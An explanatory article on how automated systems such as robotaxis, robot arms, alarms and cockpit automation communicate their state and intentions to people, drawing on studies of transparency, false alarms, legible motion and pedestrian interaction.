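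The agent probably had the means to answer correctly. According to Waymo's *Fleet response* (2024), agents can watch live video from the car's outside cameras, view a 3D picture of what the car perceives, and rewind the video. The NTSB has not said which of these the agent used or for how long. Passing cars may have blocked the view, and a quick glance could catch a flashing light while it is dark.

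An outdated picture from a slow connection is unlikely to explain the agent's mistake, a possibility the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey asked about. The typical delay for Waymo's American agents is about 0.15 seconds, and the bus still had its stop arms out after the agent answered.

Shepardson (2026), in *NTSB says Waymo robotaxis illegally passed stopped school buses in new incidents*, writes that other drivers passing the bus prompted the Waymo car to send its question. The NTSB gives only the order of events. If Shepardson is right, the car treated the other drivers' illegal passing as a sign that the bus's signals might be off.

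Waymo says that its cars do not rely solely on an agent's answer and can reject it. Koopman (2026), in *Solving Edge Cases with Remote Assistance*, comments: "Apparently not for school buses". A simple calculation shows how a car could check an answer against its own evidence. Suppose the car thinks that the bus's signals are on with probability *p*, and agents answer such questions wrongly with probability *e*, whether the signals are on or off. After a "No", the probability that the signals are on is:

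pe / [pe + (1 − p)(1 − e)]

Suppose the car is 90% sure that the signals are on, and agents are wrong 5% of the time. If an agent answers "No", there is still a 32% chance that the signals are on, so the car should stay where it is and ask a second agent. If the car was only 50% sure at first, the chance after a "No" is 5%, which may still be too high when children are crossing. These numbers are invented, and Waymo does not appear to have published how its software weighs an agent's answer.

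Koopman lists five steps needed for safe remote help. The car has to recognise an unusual situation and reduce the risk, then call for help over a reliable connection. A skilled assistant has to be available, understand the situation, and have the authority to act or pass the problem on. In Austin the car stopped and asked for help, and an agent was available, so the exchange seems to have failed when the agent tried to understand the scene.

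Koopman also rejects Waymo's comparison of remote assistance to phoning a friend. A driver who phones a friend remains accountable for what happens next, but a machine cannot be accountable. He argues that anyone whose advice affects the car's behaviour has some responsibility for safety, whether or not the company calls their work driving.

The NTSB is still investigating and has not determined a probable cause. A spokesperson said at the start of the investigation that the final report would take 12 to 24 months, according to Engadget's *NTSB will investigate why Waymo's robotaxis are illegally passing school buses*.

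Some of Waymo's trouble with school buses came from software rather than from an agent's wrong answer. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) describes an earlier fault in which the software classified cars that had stopped for a bus as blocking the bus or another priority vehicle, so they drove on to clear the road. Waymo finished installing a fix on 17 November 2025, eight weeks before the Austin exchange. But Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026) reports that most of the incidents happened after the fix. NHTSA therefore opened a query into 2,895 cars on 9 November 2026 to find out whether the fix was adequate.

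### What a message can carry

A car that requests help could give the agent much more information than the one in Austin did. *Situation Awareness–Based Agent Transparency* (Chen, Procci and colleagues, 2014), a report for the US Army Research Laboratory, sets out a three-level model of what a machine should show the person working with it. The levels correspond to the three parts of situation awareness: what is happening, what it means and what will happen next. Displays based on the model often also show the machine's uncertainty.

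The table applies the model to the school bus, with invented messages.

| Content | Message from the stopped car | How it helps the agent |
|---|---|---|
| Present state and plan (level 1) | "I have stopped for a vehicle across the road." | The agent knows what the car is doing |
| Reason (level 2) | "It looks like a school bus, but other cars are passing it." | The agent can spot a bad inference |
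| Prediction (level 3) | "If you answer no, I will drive past it." | The agent can see what a mistake would lead to |
| Confidence | "I am 90% sure that its stop arms are out." | The agent knows when an answer would contradict strong evidence |

A confidence figure is useful only if it is accurate. A car that reports 90% confidence should be right about nine times in ten. If it is right only six times in ten, the figure will lead people to overtrust the car.

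People also need to tell machines things. *Agent Transparency, Situation Awareness, Mental Workload, and Operator Performance* (van de Merwe, Mallam and Nazir, 2022) discusses a model by Joseph Lyons in which information flows both ways and the machine needs to understand the person. If the Austin agent had been able to reply "No, but my view is partly blocked", the car would have had a reason to wait.

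"Transparency" here means that people can see how a machine works, as in the model of Chen and colleagues. When someone steers a robot from a distance, the word can mean nearly the opposite, that the system is so quick and natural that the operator forgets it is there.

### Does more information help?

Chen, Barnes and colleagues tested the model in simulations and report that people performed better as the machines became more transparent. People also considered the transparent machines more trustworthy, but higher trust does not necessarily mean that their trust better matched the machines' reliability.

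More direct evidence about calibration comes from an experiment by Kaniarasu and colleagues, in which a display showed how confident the robot was. *I can assure you [...] that it's going to be all right* (2017), a survey of ways machines can influence trust, reports that this indicator reduced both misuse and disuse. A changing indicator can show people when to be careful, unlike a general warning that the robot makes mistakes.

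Van de Merwe and colleagues screened 1,714 records and kept 17 experiments that compared different amounts of transparency in safety-critical work. About half were military. Overall, transparency seemed to improve situation awareness and performance without adding to workload, both when people responded to a machine's proposals and when they supervised it. The researchers do not extend this conclusion to people who only monitor a machine. Results varied with the task and the display's design, and two earlier reviews found that more transparency did not consistently improve performance.

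Too much information can undo the benefit of explaining a machine's advice. In *Agent Reasoning Transparency* (Wright, Chen and colleagues, 2017), people guided a simulated convoy with the help of a route-planning program that was right only about two-thirds of the time. People were better at rejecting the program's bad suggestions when it displayed the reasons for them, but accepted more bad suggestions again when it displayed those reasons in more detail. Perhaps people who don't have time to read everything accept the advice by default.

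Information from a machine could increase or reduce people's workload, and it can do both at once. *Robot Transparency and Anthropomorphic Attribute Effects on Human–Robot Interactions* points out that a robot that explains an unusual situation on the road saves people from guessing, while a long description or complicated animation gives them more to process. *Improving Operator Situation Awareness when Working with AI Recommender Systems* (2023) describes an experiment in which people could, or had to, examine the situation and the machine's assessment of possible routes. This took more effort, as measured by NASA-TLX, but people found the task less frustrating and thought they had done better. The information about the situation did not change their trust in the AI's abilities.

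Where the information appears may matter too. *Transparency in Multi-Human Multi-Robot Interaction* (2021) compared four versions of a display for teams of people and robots. Trust differed significantly between the versions, but one of the versions with added information produced no more trust than the version with no added information.

In *Why did my car just do that?* (2015), Jeamin Koo and colleagues put 64 students in a driving simulator with a car that could brake by itself, and varied the spoken message played just before it braked. The message could give the car's action ("The car is braking"), the reason for it ("Obstacle ahead"), or both.

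| Message | Driving | Drivers' reaction |
|---|---|---|
| What the car is doing | Worst | Less favourable than to the reason alone |
| Why | Better | Preferred |
| Both | Safest | More negative feelings |

The message about braking alone may have been unhelpful because drivers can feel a car brake, while knowing the reason helped them decide where to look. Drivers were safest with both messages together, but they disliked the combination and might switch it off. These drivers were students in a simulator, though, and a message that annoys people on their first drive might annoy them less, or much more, after a year. A manufacturer could give both messages for rare and serious hazards and only the reason the rest of the time.

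### Explanations in an emergency

People who must act within seconds have little time for an explanation. Nayyar, Zoloty and colleagues tested what a robot should say to people during an emergency in a simulated office in *Exploring the Effect of Explanations during Robot-Guided Emergency Evacuation*. The robot had already led each person on a pointless detour, and a crowd was running the other way. About 60 people saw each message. The figures for no message came from the group's earlier experiment with the same simulation.

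| Robot's message | Share who followed |
|---|---|
| None | 12% |
| A request to follow it | 22% |
| The same request, "because I am a robot" | 25% |
| "because I am an emergency robot" | 32% |
| "because I know the closest exit" | 44% |

Only the last two messages had a significantly larger effect than no message. "Because I am a robot" is an empty explanation, since people could already see that it was a robot. This message did not do significantly better than the plain request, so the experiment does not show that people respond to an explanation regardless of its content.

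The most persuasive message has a different problem, because the robot had no closer exit to offer. Both exits in the simulation were the same distance away. People followed the robot because of a claim they could not check, even though it had just led them in a figure of eight.

The researchers then compared a 14-word version of the message about the closest exit with a 64-word version, in which the robot also described the emergency and how it knew the exits. The longer message did not increase the share of followers (39%, against 42% for the short one), and people who received it took 7.47 seconds longer to get out. The researchers report a p-value of 0.004 for this delay, but their test statistic corresponds to about 0.05, which is weaker evidence. Some delay is still likely, because the 50 extra words take time to read or hear.

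### Mode confusion

Many machines have several modes, and a person's action can have different effects in each. Mode confusion occurs when a person misjudges which mode the machine is in. For example, a driver might take her hands off the wheel because she thinks the car is steering, when only its speed control is on.

The crash of Asiana Airlines Flight 214 is an example. On 6 July 2013, the Boeing 777 was too high as it approached San Francisco. The pilot selected an autopilot mode that made the aircraft begin to climb, so he disconnected the autopilot and pulled the thrust levers back to idle. This put the automatic throttle into a "hold" mode, in which it no longer controlled the aircraft's speed, but the pilot believed it would still keep the aircraft from flying too slowly. The speed fell to about 103 knots, below the target of 137, and the aircraft struck a seawall short of the runway.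 Three of the 307 people on board died.

In its 2014 report on the crash, the NTSB named the unintended loss of automatic speed control as one of the causes, along with the crew's poor handling of the descent, failure to monitor the speed and delay in abandoning the landing. It also blamed the complexity of the automation, which Boeing's manuals and the airline's training had not explained well enough.

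The cockpit display did show the word "HOLD". In Chen and colleagues' terms, the pilots had information about the machine's present state but not about what would follow from it. A message such as "Automatic throttle will not maintain speed" would have been harder to misunderstand. But a display of every consequence of every mode would be unreadable, so designers have to choose which consequences matter at a given moment. Fewer modes would avoid some of the problem.

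### Sight, sound, touch and timing

A message also has to reach the person in time. Drivers in the takeover experiments responded sooner to a sound or vibration than to a purely visual request, probably because people can notice these signals wherever they are looking.

Each sense has drawbacks as a channel for a machine's messages. Pictures and text can carry detail and stay available until someone reads them, but the person has to be looking. Speech can give a reason, but it takes a few seconds and competes with conversation. A simple tone is faster but does not give a reason, and noise can drown it out. *A Narrative Review on In-Hospital Alarm Fatigue and Telemetry Monitoring Failure* reports that noise in intensive care units regularly exceeds safe limits and can mask critical alarms. A vibrating seat works in a noisy place and does not disturb anyone else, but it can convey little more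 than urgency or direction. Designers therefore often use a sound or vibration to get attention and a display to explain the problem.

The earlier a machine warns people, the more likely the warning is to be wrong. If a car warns its driver about a pedestrian five seconds ahead, the driver has time to brake gently, but the pedestrian may well stop at the kerb. A warning one second before impact can be almost certain to be right, but the driver can do very little by then. In the Tempe crash, the alert sounded 0.2 seconds before impact.

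The same trade-off determines how many false alarms a system produces. Suppose that a missed danger costs *M*, a false alarm costs *F*, and the machine estimates the probability of danger as *p*. An alarm is worthwhile if:

pM > (1 − p)F, or p > F / (F + M)

If a missed danger is 99 times as bad as a false alarm, the machine minimizes expected harm by sounding an alarm whenever the probability of danger exceeds 1%. Alarms at that threshold will be false 99 times out of 100, even though the designer has made a sensible choice. In practice, the threshold should be higher, because each false alarm also makes people less likely to respond to the next one. The calculation leaves this out because it treats false alarms as separate nuisances, each equally bad.

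False alarms can also affect what people do when an alarm is silent. Researchers distinguish compliance, which means acting when the alarm sounds, from reliance, which means not checking while it is quiet. Stephen Dixon, Christopher Wickens and Jason McCarley studied both in *On the Independence of Compliance and Reliance* (2007), using an experiment in which 32 students did a tracking task while an automated aid helped them monitor a system for faults. An aid that tended to miss faults seemed to reduce only reliance, as one would expect, but one prone to false alarms reduced both and did more harm to overall performance. Frequent false alarms may therefore make people lose confidence in a system altogether, though students in a short experiment do not face the consequences of a missed fault.

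Besides raising the threshold, designers can have a machine give a quiet visual caution when danger is possible and save the loud alarm for when it is likely, so that people learn that the loud alarm usually signals real danger. The machine can also show the evidence for an alarm, which lets people dismiss a false one quickly. Adding more displays does not always help. The hospital review describes central monitors that show dozens of measurements for several patients at once, which divides staff's attention and makes it harder to notice the measurement that matters.

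### When communication breaks down

Robots sometimes stop responding. In *Swift Trust in Mobile Ad Hoc Human-Robot Teams*, Milivojevic, Yusuf and colleagues (2024) asked 22 people, including a police officer and a firefighter, to search a large room for imaginary gas leaks with two wheeled robots. Participants used a tablet to scan codes on the walls, and some codes meant that a pipe was damaged and they had to call a robot to inspect it. Hidden experimenters drove the robots.

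For half of the participants, the robots stopped responding from the third minute to the sixth. The tablet first displayed "Possible communications problem", then "Robot is unavailable" whenever a participant called a robot.

| | Full communication | Three-minute interruption |
|---|---|---|
| Messages sent to the two robots | 12.4 | 35.4 |
| Codes people scanned alone | 5.3 | 6.4 |
| Joint inspections | 4.9 | 4.4 |
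| Time to finish | 6 min 15 s | 8 min 28 s |

People who experienced the interruption trusted the robots significantly less afterwards than the others did. They sent nearly three times as many messages, partly because they kept pressing the button. The number of joint inspections did not differ significantly, apparently because people carried on alone and returned to the damaged pipes later. The interruption did not stop the work, but it added two minutes, which could matter a great deal in a real gas leak.

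Participants disagreed about why the robots had stopped responding. Some suspected a signal fault, some thought the robots were doing something more important, and others called them rude or selfish. One participant first assumed a technical problem but began to doubt the robots' integrity after three or four failed calls. Several said their trust returned only partly when the robots started responding again.

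The message "Robot is unavailable" described the robot's present state but gave no reason or prediction. "Signal lost; the robot is continuing its route and should reconnect within three minutes" would have helped people decide whether to wait. Such a message might have prevented some of the loss of trust, but nobody in the experiment received one, so the results cannot separate the effect of the interruption from the effect of the poor message. A real robot that has lost its signal could not send an explanation, so the tablet would have to supply one, using a plan that the person and the robot already shared.

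Driverless cars need such a plan too. Several companies told Markey's office that their vehicles are often designed to pull over or otherwise reach a safe state if they cannot communicate with an agent in time. The right plan depends on where the car is. The car beside the Austin school bus was already stopped and could safely have waited until the bus drove away. During the San Francisco blackout, some of the cars that stopped to wait for an answer blocked emergency vehicles.

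## How can a robot's movement show what it is about to do?

People can watch how a robot moves even when its messages fail to arrive or when, like many robot arms, it has no screen or voice. When two people clear a table and one reaches for an empty bottle, the other can start on the plate beside it without a word. Anca Dragan (2015), in *Legible Robot Motion Planning*, uses this example to explain what most robots lack. Their motion is purely functional, meaning it reaches the goal and avoids collisions, however strange the route looks to people nearby.

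### Predictable and legible motion

A robot can show what it is about to do by moving so that an observer who does not know its goal can infer it quickly and confidently. Dragan, Lee and Srinivasa (2013), in *Legibility and Predictability of Robot Motion*, called this legible motion and distinguished it from predictable motion, which matches what an observer who already knows the goal would expect. They argued that the two properties often conflict, although engineers had often assumed that a robot that moves as people expect will also make its intentions clear.

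The two properties depend on reasoning in opposite directions. If you know that a colleague wants coffee, you expect him to pour beans into the grinder, but if you first see him pouring the beans, you infer that he wants coffee.

When possible goals are close together, the movement people expect may not show early on which one the robot is aiming for. If a robot reaches straight for the right-hand one of two neighbouring cups, as people would expect, for much of the way its hand could be heading for either. Swinging the hand out to the right first makes the goal clear sooner, but people don't expect the swing. Dragan and Srinivasa (2014), in *Integrating human observer inferences into robot motion planning*, compare this difference to handwriting, which people make neat for other readers but not in a diary.

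When the cups are far apart, the robot can take the direct path and still show clearly which one it is reaching for. Exaggerating the movement doesn't help when the robot is reaching for the middle of three cups in a row, because a swing to either side would suggest a neighbouring cup.

### The mathematics

The model assumes that people expect a robot to be efficient. Every path has a cost, *C*, which stands for whatever the observer thinks the robot is trying to keep low, such as the length of the path. Predictability falls as cost rises:

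predictability = exp(−C)

Here exp(*x*) means the number 2.718… raised to the power *x*, so each extra unit of cost reduces predictability by about 63%.

An observer who does not know the goal considers how efficient the movement so far would be as a way of reaching each possible goal. The observer's belief in a goal *G* is:

belief in G = (1/Z) × P(G) × exp(−C(S→Q) − V(Q, G)) / exp(−V(S, G))

- *S* is the robot's starting point and *Q* is where it is now.
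- *C*(*S*→*Q*) is the cost of the path so far.
- *V*(*Q*, *G*) is the cost of the cheapest way on from *Q* to *G*, and *V*(*S*, *G*) is the cost of the cheapest path from the start.
- *P*(*G*) is how likely the observer thought *G* was before the robot moved.
- *Z* is the number that makes the beliefs in all the goals add up to 1.

The formula comes from Bayes' rule, the standard rule for updating a belief on new evidence, and the assumption that paths become exponentially less likely as they become less efficient. A goal is therefore judged less likely if the robot has taken a roundabout route toward it.

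Legibility is the observer's average belief in the true goal, *G\**, over the whole movement:

legibility = ∫ (belief in G* at time t) × f(t) dt / ∫ f(t) dt

The weight *f*(*t*) is larger earlier in the movement, when the observer most needs help. A simple choice is *f*(*t*) = *T* − *t*, where *T* is the movement's duration.

For example, suppose that cost is path length and a robot starts at (0, 0). It is heading for a goal on the right at (1, 4), but an observer thinks a goal on the left at (−1, 4) is equally likely. Halfway along the straight path, at (0.5, 2), the robot is 2.06 units from the right goal and 2.50 from the left. The path so far costs the same whichever goal the robot has, so it cancels out, and so does the distance from the start, which is 4.12 for both goals. The observer's belief in the right goal is therefore:

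exp(−2.06) / [exp(−2.06) + exp(−2.50)] = 0.61

Suppose the robot goes through (1.5, 2) instead. There it is still 2.06 units from the right goal but 3.20 from the left, and the belief rises to 0.76. The path is about 11% longer, which makes it about 35% less predictable by the formula. The table shows both paths, assuming that the robot moves upwards at a steady rate.

| Height reached | Belief in the right goal, straight path | Belief in the right goal, detour |
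|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 1 | 0.54 | 0.61 |
| 2 | 0.61 | 0.76 |
| 3 | 0.73 | 0.81 |
| 4 | 0.88 | 0.88 |

Legibility is about 0.56 for the straight path and 0.62 for the detour when the five rows are weighted 4, 3, 2, 1 and 0. Belief does not reach 1 even when the robot arrives, because the model allows that the robot may be passing through on its way to the other goal. Larger detours soon bring little extra benefit. A path through (5, 2) would raise belief at the halfway point only to 0.86 but be 2.4 times as long as the straight path.

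Dragan and Srinivasa's software started with the direct path and adjusted it repeatedly to raise the legibility score. This process produced the swing, although they had not programmed the robot to use exaggeration, a standard technique in animation.

### Do people see the difference?

Dragan and Srinivasa describe an online experiment that tested the model with 432 people. Participants watched videos of a dot, a two-armed robot called HERB, or a person moving towards one of two neighbouring goals, either directly or with an exaggerated swing. The researchers cropped out the person's head so that viewers could not follow the person's gaze.

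Some participants drew the path they expected, then rated how well each video matched it. The direct path scored 0.8 points higher than the legible one on a seven-point scale. Other participants stopped the video as soon as they thought they knew the robot's goal. They scored higher the earlier they guessed correctly, and zero if they guessed wrongly. Scores averaged 6.75 for the legible path and 5.73 for the direct one, while random guessing would have averaged 2.5. Both effects were small, explaining about 2% of the variation in people's answers.

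The direct path was clearly more predictable for the dot. The researchers report the same for the human, but the printed p-value, 0.28, would not be significant and may be a misprint. For HERB, the direct reach was no more predictable than the exaggerated one. When the researchers asked five more people how they expected HERB to reach for the object, each gave a different answer. One person thought its large hand would knock over the other object if it reached straight ahead, and another expected it to move one joint at a time. The model depends on knowing what observers consider efficient, and people may not agree about an unfamiliar machine.

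The model can also give high legibility scores to absurd movements. The cost function in *Generating Legible Motion* (Dragan and Srinivasa, 2013) is based on squared speed instead of length, and with it a wider swing can always improve the score. Real observers might decide that the robot was broken or heading somewhere else. The researchers therefore set a maximum cost for the path, which they call a trust region because the model can be trusted only within it.

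To find a suitable limit on curvature, researchers analysed guesses about where a dot was heading from 297 people, who each watched it follow one of seven paths, from direct to extremely curved. Legibility rose with curvature at first and then levelled off, but it did not fall significantly, although the researchers had expected it to. Most people who saw the most curved paths stopped the video near the beginning, so their answers provided little information about the middle of the path. In a follow-up, 90 people watched the first half of a path before guessing. They were more confident with a moderate curve than with either the direct path or the most extreme one. Those who saw the extreme path were also more likely to think that the dot was heading for neither goal.

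### Making tea with a robot

In *Effects of Robot Motion on Human-Robot Collaboration*, Dragan, Bauman and colleagues (2015) had 18 people work with a real robot instead of watching a video and guessing what it would do. The robot fetched a coloured cup for each tea order, and the participant collected ingredients from bins of the matching colour. To start early, participants had to work out which cup the robot was reaching for. Each participant did the task with three types of robot motion (functional, predictable and legible).

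When the cups were close together, people identified the right one 33% sooner with legible motion than with predictable motion, and 17 of the 18 were faster. When the cups were far apart, there was no difference, as the model predicts. Twelve people preferred the legible motion overall.

The time to complete an order did not differ significantly between legible and predictable motion. Some people guessed the cup early but then looked back at the robot to check, which used up some of the time they had gained. The experiment also made every reach last equally long, so the robot's hand had to move faster along the longer, legible path. A robot already moving at the highest speed permitted near people would instead need more time for the legible path.

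Functional motion did much worse than the other two. The comparison was harsh, though, because its planning software could produce many paths and the researchers deliberately used the least legible of a small set. One participant said the robot "tricked me", and another thought it had its own agenda.

Participants also tended to rate the legible motion as more predictable than the direct motion, even though they had practised with the direct one. The researchers then showed both motions to 16 people online who had not done the tea-making task. These people chose the direct motion about 70% of the time when asked which was closer to what they had expected. People may call a movement predictable because it was easy to work with, so a questionnaire after a shared task is a poor way to find out what they expected beforehand.

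### What the observer can see

In the original model, the observer can see exactly where the robot is at every moment. Nikolaidis, Dragan and Srinivasa (2016), in *Viewpoint-Based Legibility Optimization*, point out that real people watch from one place, where a swing to the right may be barely visible. They therefore scored the path as it appears in the observer's view. For someone watching from the side, the robot's hand then swings upwards instead of to the right, because the more distant bottle looks higher than the nearer one.

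Researchers tested whether people can guess a robot's goal more accurately when its motion suits their viewpoint, using videos of a simulated robot arm and 278 responses. People guessed correctly 44% of the time when the motion suited their viewpoint and 20% when it did not. The improvement is large, but accuracy was still poor. If people were choosing between two bottles, as in the paper's illustrations, random guessing would have been right about 50% of the time. The researchers suggest that the robot may also need to move its head and body.

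Objects can also hide part of a robot's movement. In the extended model, the robot goes straight while hidden and exaggerates its movement only when the observer can see it. In an experiment with 94 usable responses, a dot passed behind a cover with a small window. People found the dot's goal easier to infer when its path went past the window than when it followed the original model's path, which missed the window.

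Motion adapted to one person's viewpoint can be less clear to somebody else. A robot arm with workers on two sides may have to make its motion clear to only one side, or use a light or sound that everyone can notice.

### Straight paths and practice

Some experimenters have found that straight movements express a robot's intention better than curved ones. Others have found no single best kind of motion, because simple and straight movements can be as clear as those planned to be legible, depending on how human the robot looks. The results with HERB make this less surprising, since an exaggerated path stands out only if the observer has a fairly definite idea of the normal one.

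People might also learn how a robot moves, which would make special movements less necessary. Dragan and Srinivasa (2014), in *Familiarization to Robot Motion*, showed 25 people 13 videos of the robot HERB reaching for a bottle in different places. Before and after watching, they tried to pick out HERB's real movement from three candidates. Their accuracy rose from 62% to 77%, but it did not improve for bottle positions that were not in the videos.

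A less natural motion that used the shoulder more and the wrist less was harder to learn. Accuracy in another group rose from 34%, about chance level, to 48%, and showing people 21 or 29 examples did not raise it further. Robot designers therefore cannot rely on users getting used to whatever motion they choose.

The researchers asked 16 people to stand as close to HERB as they could while still feeling confident that its arm would not hit them. After training, in which they watched the robot move, they stood about 19 cm closer on average, and half of them were too close to be safe. Dragan and Srinivasa suggest that less predictable motion might sometimes be safer because it discourages overtrust. But people would also find it harder to keep out of the robot's way, so a physical barrier or a robot that stops when someone comes near seems a better solution.

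Practice also can't remove the ambiguity between similar movements. Someone who knows exactly how a robot reaches for each of two neighbouring cups still can't tell which cup is the target while the two paths look alike. But practice might teach people what an exaggerated swing means, so that a smaller one would be enough.

### When the observer is moving too

People who share a corridor with a robot have to move as well as watch. In *Intent Representation and Human Distraction Modulate the Effects of Legible Robot Motion*, Goyal, Stratton and Mavrogiannis (2026) argue that a pedestrian mainly needs to know on which side the robot will pass. Pedestrians may not care where it is going. In the study, 45 people walked back and forth along a two-metre-wide hallway while a wheeled robot came the other way. Each person met five versions of the robot's software and rated the robot's competence and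 their own discomfort from 1 to 9.

| What the robot's movement was meant to show | Competence | Discomfort |
|---|---|---|
| The passing side that was already emerging | 5.75 | 2.52 |
| A passing side adapted to the person's movement | 5.66 | 2.30 |
| A passing side chosen at random beforehand | 5.05 | 2.95 |
| Nothing; it only avoided collisions | 5.05 | 2.53 |
| Its destination | 4.62 | 3.09 |

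People rated the two adaptive versions as significantly more competent than the other three. They also sped up and slowed down less whenever the robot signalled which side it would pass on than when it signalled its destination or nothing. Signalling the destination didn't help because everyone could already see which end of the hallway the robot was heading for. The most legible path to that end was also the most direct, so the robot tended to drive down the middle. One participant complained that it "took the same path I was moving".

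Legibility may not be the only cause of these results. People's ratings of how quickly and accurately they could tell where the robot was heading did not differ significantly between versions. The passing-side versions also moved the robot out of the way, so people may have walked more smoothly because they had more room. An experimenter could separate the two explanations by giving people the same room in every version while varying how early the robot showed which side it would pass on.

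Pedestrians may also be looking at their phones. Goyal and colleagues represent inattention by dividing every cost in the belief formula by λ, a number that is larger for more distracted people. In the worked example, raising λ from 1 to 2 lowers the halfway belief from 0.61 to 0.55 on the straight path and from 0.76 to 0.64 on the detour. The detour is still clearer than the straight path, but a distracted observer learns less from it than an attentive one. In a second study of 45 people, legible motion still helped distracted people walk smoothly, but their ratings of the robot did not consistently improve.

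A legible movement can also show a person which goal the robot has inferred. In shared control, a person steers a robot while software infers the person's goal and helps to reach it. *Legible Shared Autonomy* (2026) describes a system that exaggerates the robot's movement towards the inferred goal, so that the person can see that the guess is right and stop steering sooner. In physical trials, this reduced users' effort by 27% but increased the average task time from 9.9 to 11.1 seconds. If the guess were wrong, the exaggeration would make the mistake easier to see but would also take the robot further from where the person wanted it.

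### Robots that learn how to move

Dragan and Srinivasa calculated each path using a formula they had written to score possible paths. Newer controllers often learn from examples instead. A diffusion model, the kind of software behind many image generators, can start with random noise and refine it step by step into a path for a robot. Because the noise is different every time, the robot may take different paths to the same cup.

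Such variation can make motion harder to interpret. A swing to the right is informative only if the robot would probably have moved differently when reaching for the other cup. If the robot sometimes swings wide for no reason, people should give each swing less weight, which has much the same effect in the model as distraction. They may also find it harder to learn what to expect, given that HERB's viewers had trouble learning even a consistent way of moving.

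Jacquet Crétides, Abrini and colleagues (2026), in *Encoding Predictability and Legibility for Style-Conditioned Diffusion Policy*, tried to make a learned controller exaggerate its movements only when necessary. For each of two tasks, they trained a diffusion model on 200 simulated movements, from almost straight to very curved. They left this model unchanged and added two small modules, one trained on the most legible fifth of the movements and the other on the most efficient fifth. The robot uses the legible style if another possible goal lies inside an ellipse around its route, and the efficient style otherwise.

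The researchers compared this controller with the original diffusion model and with Legibility Diffuser, an earlier design that always steers away from the wrong goal. Their score combines distance from the wrong goal with efficiency, and higher is better. It gives more weight to distance when the goals are close together and to efficiency when they are far apart.

| Controller | Arm, ambiguous goals | Arm, clear goals | Wheeled robot, ambiguous goals | Wheeled robot, clear goals |
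|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original diffusion model | 0.52 | 0.61 | 0.50 | 0.61 |
| Legibility Diffuser | 0.61 | 0.43 | 0.62 | 0.32 |
| New controller | 0.58 | 0.74 | 0.59 | 0.76 |

The new controller did nearly as well as Legibility Diffuser when the goals were ambiguous and much better when they were clear. However, the score rewards the switch between styles that the researchers built into their controller, and it measures distance from the wrong goal instead of what an observer believes. The results come from simulation. The researchers also ran the controller on a real arm, but they have not yet tested whether people understand its movements. The controller took about five seconds to generate a path, which is too slow for a robot that has to respond to someone walking towards it.

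Switching between styles might itself confuse people. If somebody nudged a cup across the edge of the ellipse, the robot could change from a direct reach to a wide swing. *Controlling Intent Expressiveness in Robot Motion with Diffusion Models* (2025) describes a controller with an adjustable level of legibility, which could allow a more gradual change. The paper tests it only on simulated reaching tasks and leaves experiments with people for later.

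Those experiments should show people many runs of the same task, because an average can hide a few misleading movements. If a robot usually makes its goal clear but occasionally swings towards the wrong cup, people may learn to rely on its movements and then put a hand in its way.

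## How do driverless cars get along with other people on the road?

At a crossing without traffic lights, a pedestrian has to judge whether an approaching car will stop. Most of the evidence comes from the car's speed, its position in the lane and whether it has begun to slow. The driver may also nod, wave or make eye contact. Drivers judge pedestrians in much the same way, by how fast they are walking, how close they are to the kerb and whether they have looked round.

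Pedestrians can still see a driverless car's speed and position, but they cannot use eye contact with a driver as one way of checking that they have been seen, and they cannot be sure that the car will respond to a wave. A person in the driver's seat can be more misleading than an empty seat, because someone using a Level 3 feature may look up from a film and make eye contact with a pedestrian while playing no part in whether the car stops.

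Losing drivers' signals matters less if people seldom used them. Yee Mun Lee and colleagues reported in 2020 that road users rarely use gestures or other explicit communication in today's traffic. This is plausible because glare often hides a driver's face, and a pedestrian may have to decide whether to cross while the car is still 40 metres away. Gestures probably matter most in awkward situations, such as when a driver and a pedestrian are each waiting for the other to go.

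### Ghost drivers

To study reactions to driverless cars before many were on the road, researchers fitted fake self-driving equipment to the outside of a car and hid its human driver in a seat costume (Rothenbücher, Li and colleagues, 2015, *Ghost driver*). In the first trials, more than 80% of participants believed the car was driving itself.

The same team then observed 67 people who met the car at a crosswalk and a traffic circle. Rothenbücher, Li and colleagues (2016) report in *Ghost Driver* that people who saw no driver still dealt with the car smoothly, except when it moved into the crosswalk just as they were about to cross.

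People may act differently around a driverless car. *On-Road and Online Studies to Investigate Beliefs and Behaviors* (Li, Currano and colleagues, 2020) reports a Dutch field study with 130 participants, in which pedestrians changed their behaviour when they met a car with a hidden driver. The size of the group they were in also made a difference.

Many people don't notice that the driver is missing. Cyclists can see an empty seat if they look for one, but they usually have no reason to look. In *Understanding cyclists' perception of driverless vehicles through eye-tracking and interviews* (2024), cyclists rode the same route four times and met a car on each lap, twice with a visible driver and twice with a driver hidden in a seat costume. Only about 30% mentioned the missing driver afterwards, but when the researchers asked them to call out whether there was a driver, they were right 93%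 of the time.

These experiments are better evidence of how people react to an empty driver's seat than of how they react to self-driving software. A person in a costume still decides when to brake, and even a driver trained to imitate a machine may give way as a considerate human would. Newer experiments can use cars that drive themselves. In *Peeking Ahead of the Field Study* (2026), 20 people in Japan met an automated vehicle that either stopped for them or drove past. The participants were mostly young men and the weather was sunny on all three days, so even this experiment covers only a small part of what happens on a street.

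### Displays or early braking?

Some engineers want to replace the driver's signals with external displays, such as lights, symbols, text or a pair of eyes on the front of the car. *Importance of Instruction for Pedestrian-Automated Driving Vehicle Interaction* (2021) supports this idea with an experiment in a car park under a Japanese stadium. Researchers hid the driver of a Toyota Prius behind mirror film and put a dummy steering wheel on the other side of the car. People found this car harder to understand than an ordinary one and hesitated more before crossing. A display helped, and after the researchers explained what it meant, people felt as comfortable as they did with an ordinary car and hesitated no more than they did with one.

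The explanation is a weakness because pedestrians on a real street would not get one. The car also averaged about 4 km/h, a slow walking pace, which gave people plenty of time to read the display.

Researchers tested several displays on a car with a hidden driver among pedestrians going about their day on a university campus in Nottingham. *‘Ghost driver’ study uses visual displays to communicate with pedestrians* (Road Safety GB, 2023) reports that people trusted some displays more than others. A display with eyes attracted the most attention, and people found it clearer than a strip of lights. *On face value* (Large, Harvey and colleagues, 2025) describes this work on human-like displays in full. However, eyes that appear to look at a pedestrian help only if the car has detected that person.

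*The Case for Implicit External Human-Machine Interfaces for Autonomous Vehicles* (2019) argues that a car's motion may be enough to communicate with pedestrians in routine encounters. The researchers hid the driver of a car so that it looked driverless, then drove it through everyday traffic without any external display. Some pedestrians were surprised and others did not notice anything unusual, but all crossed in front of it.

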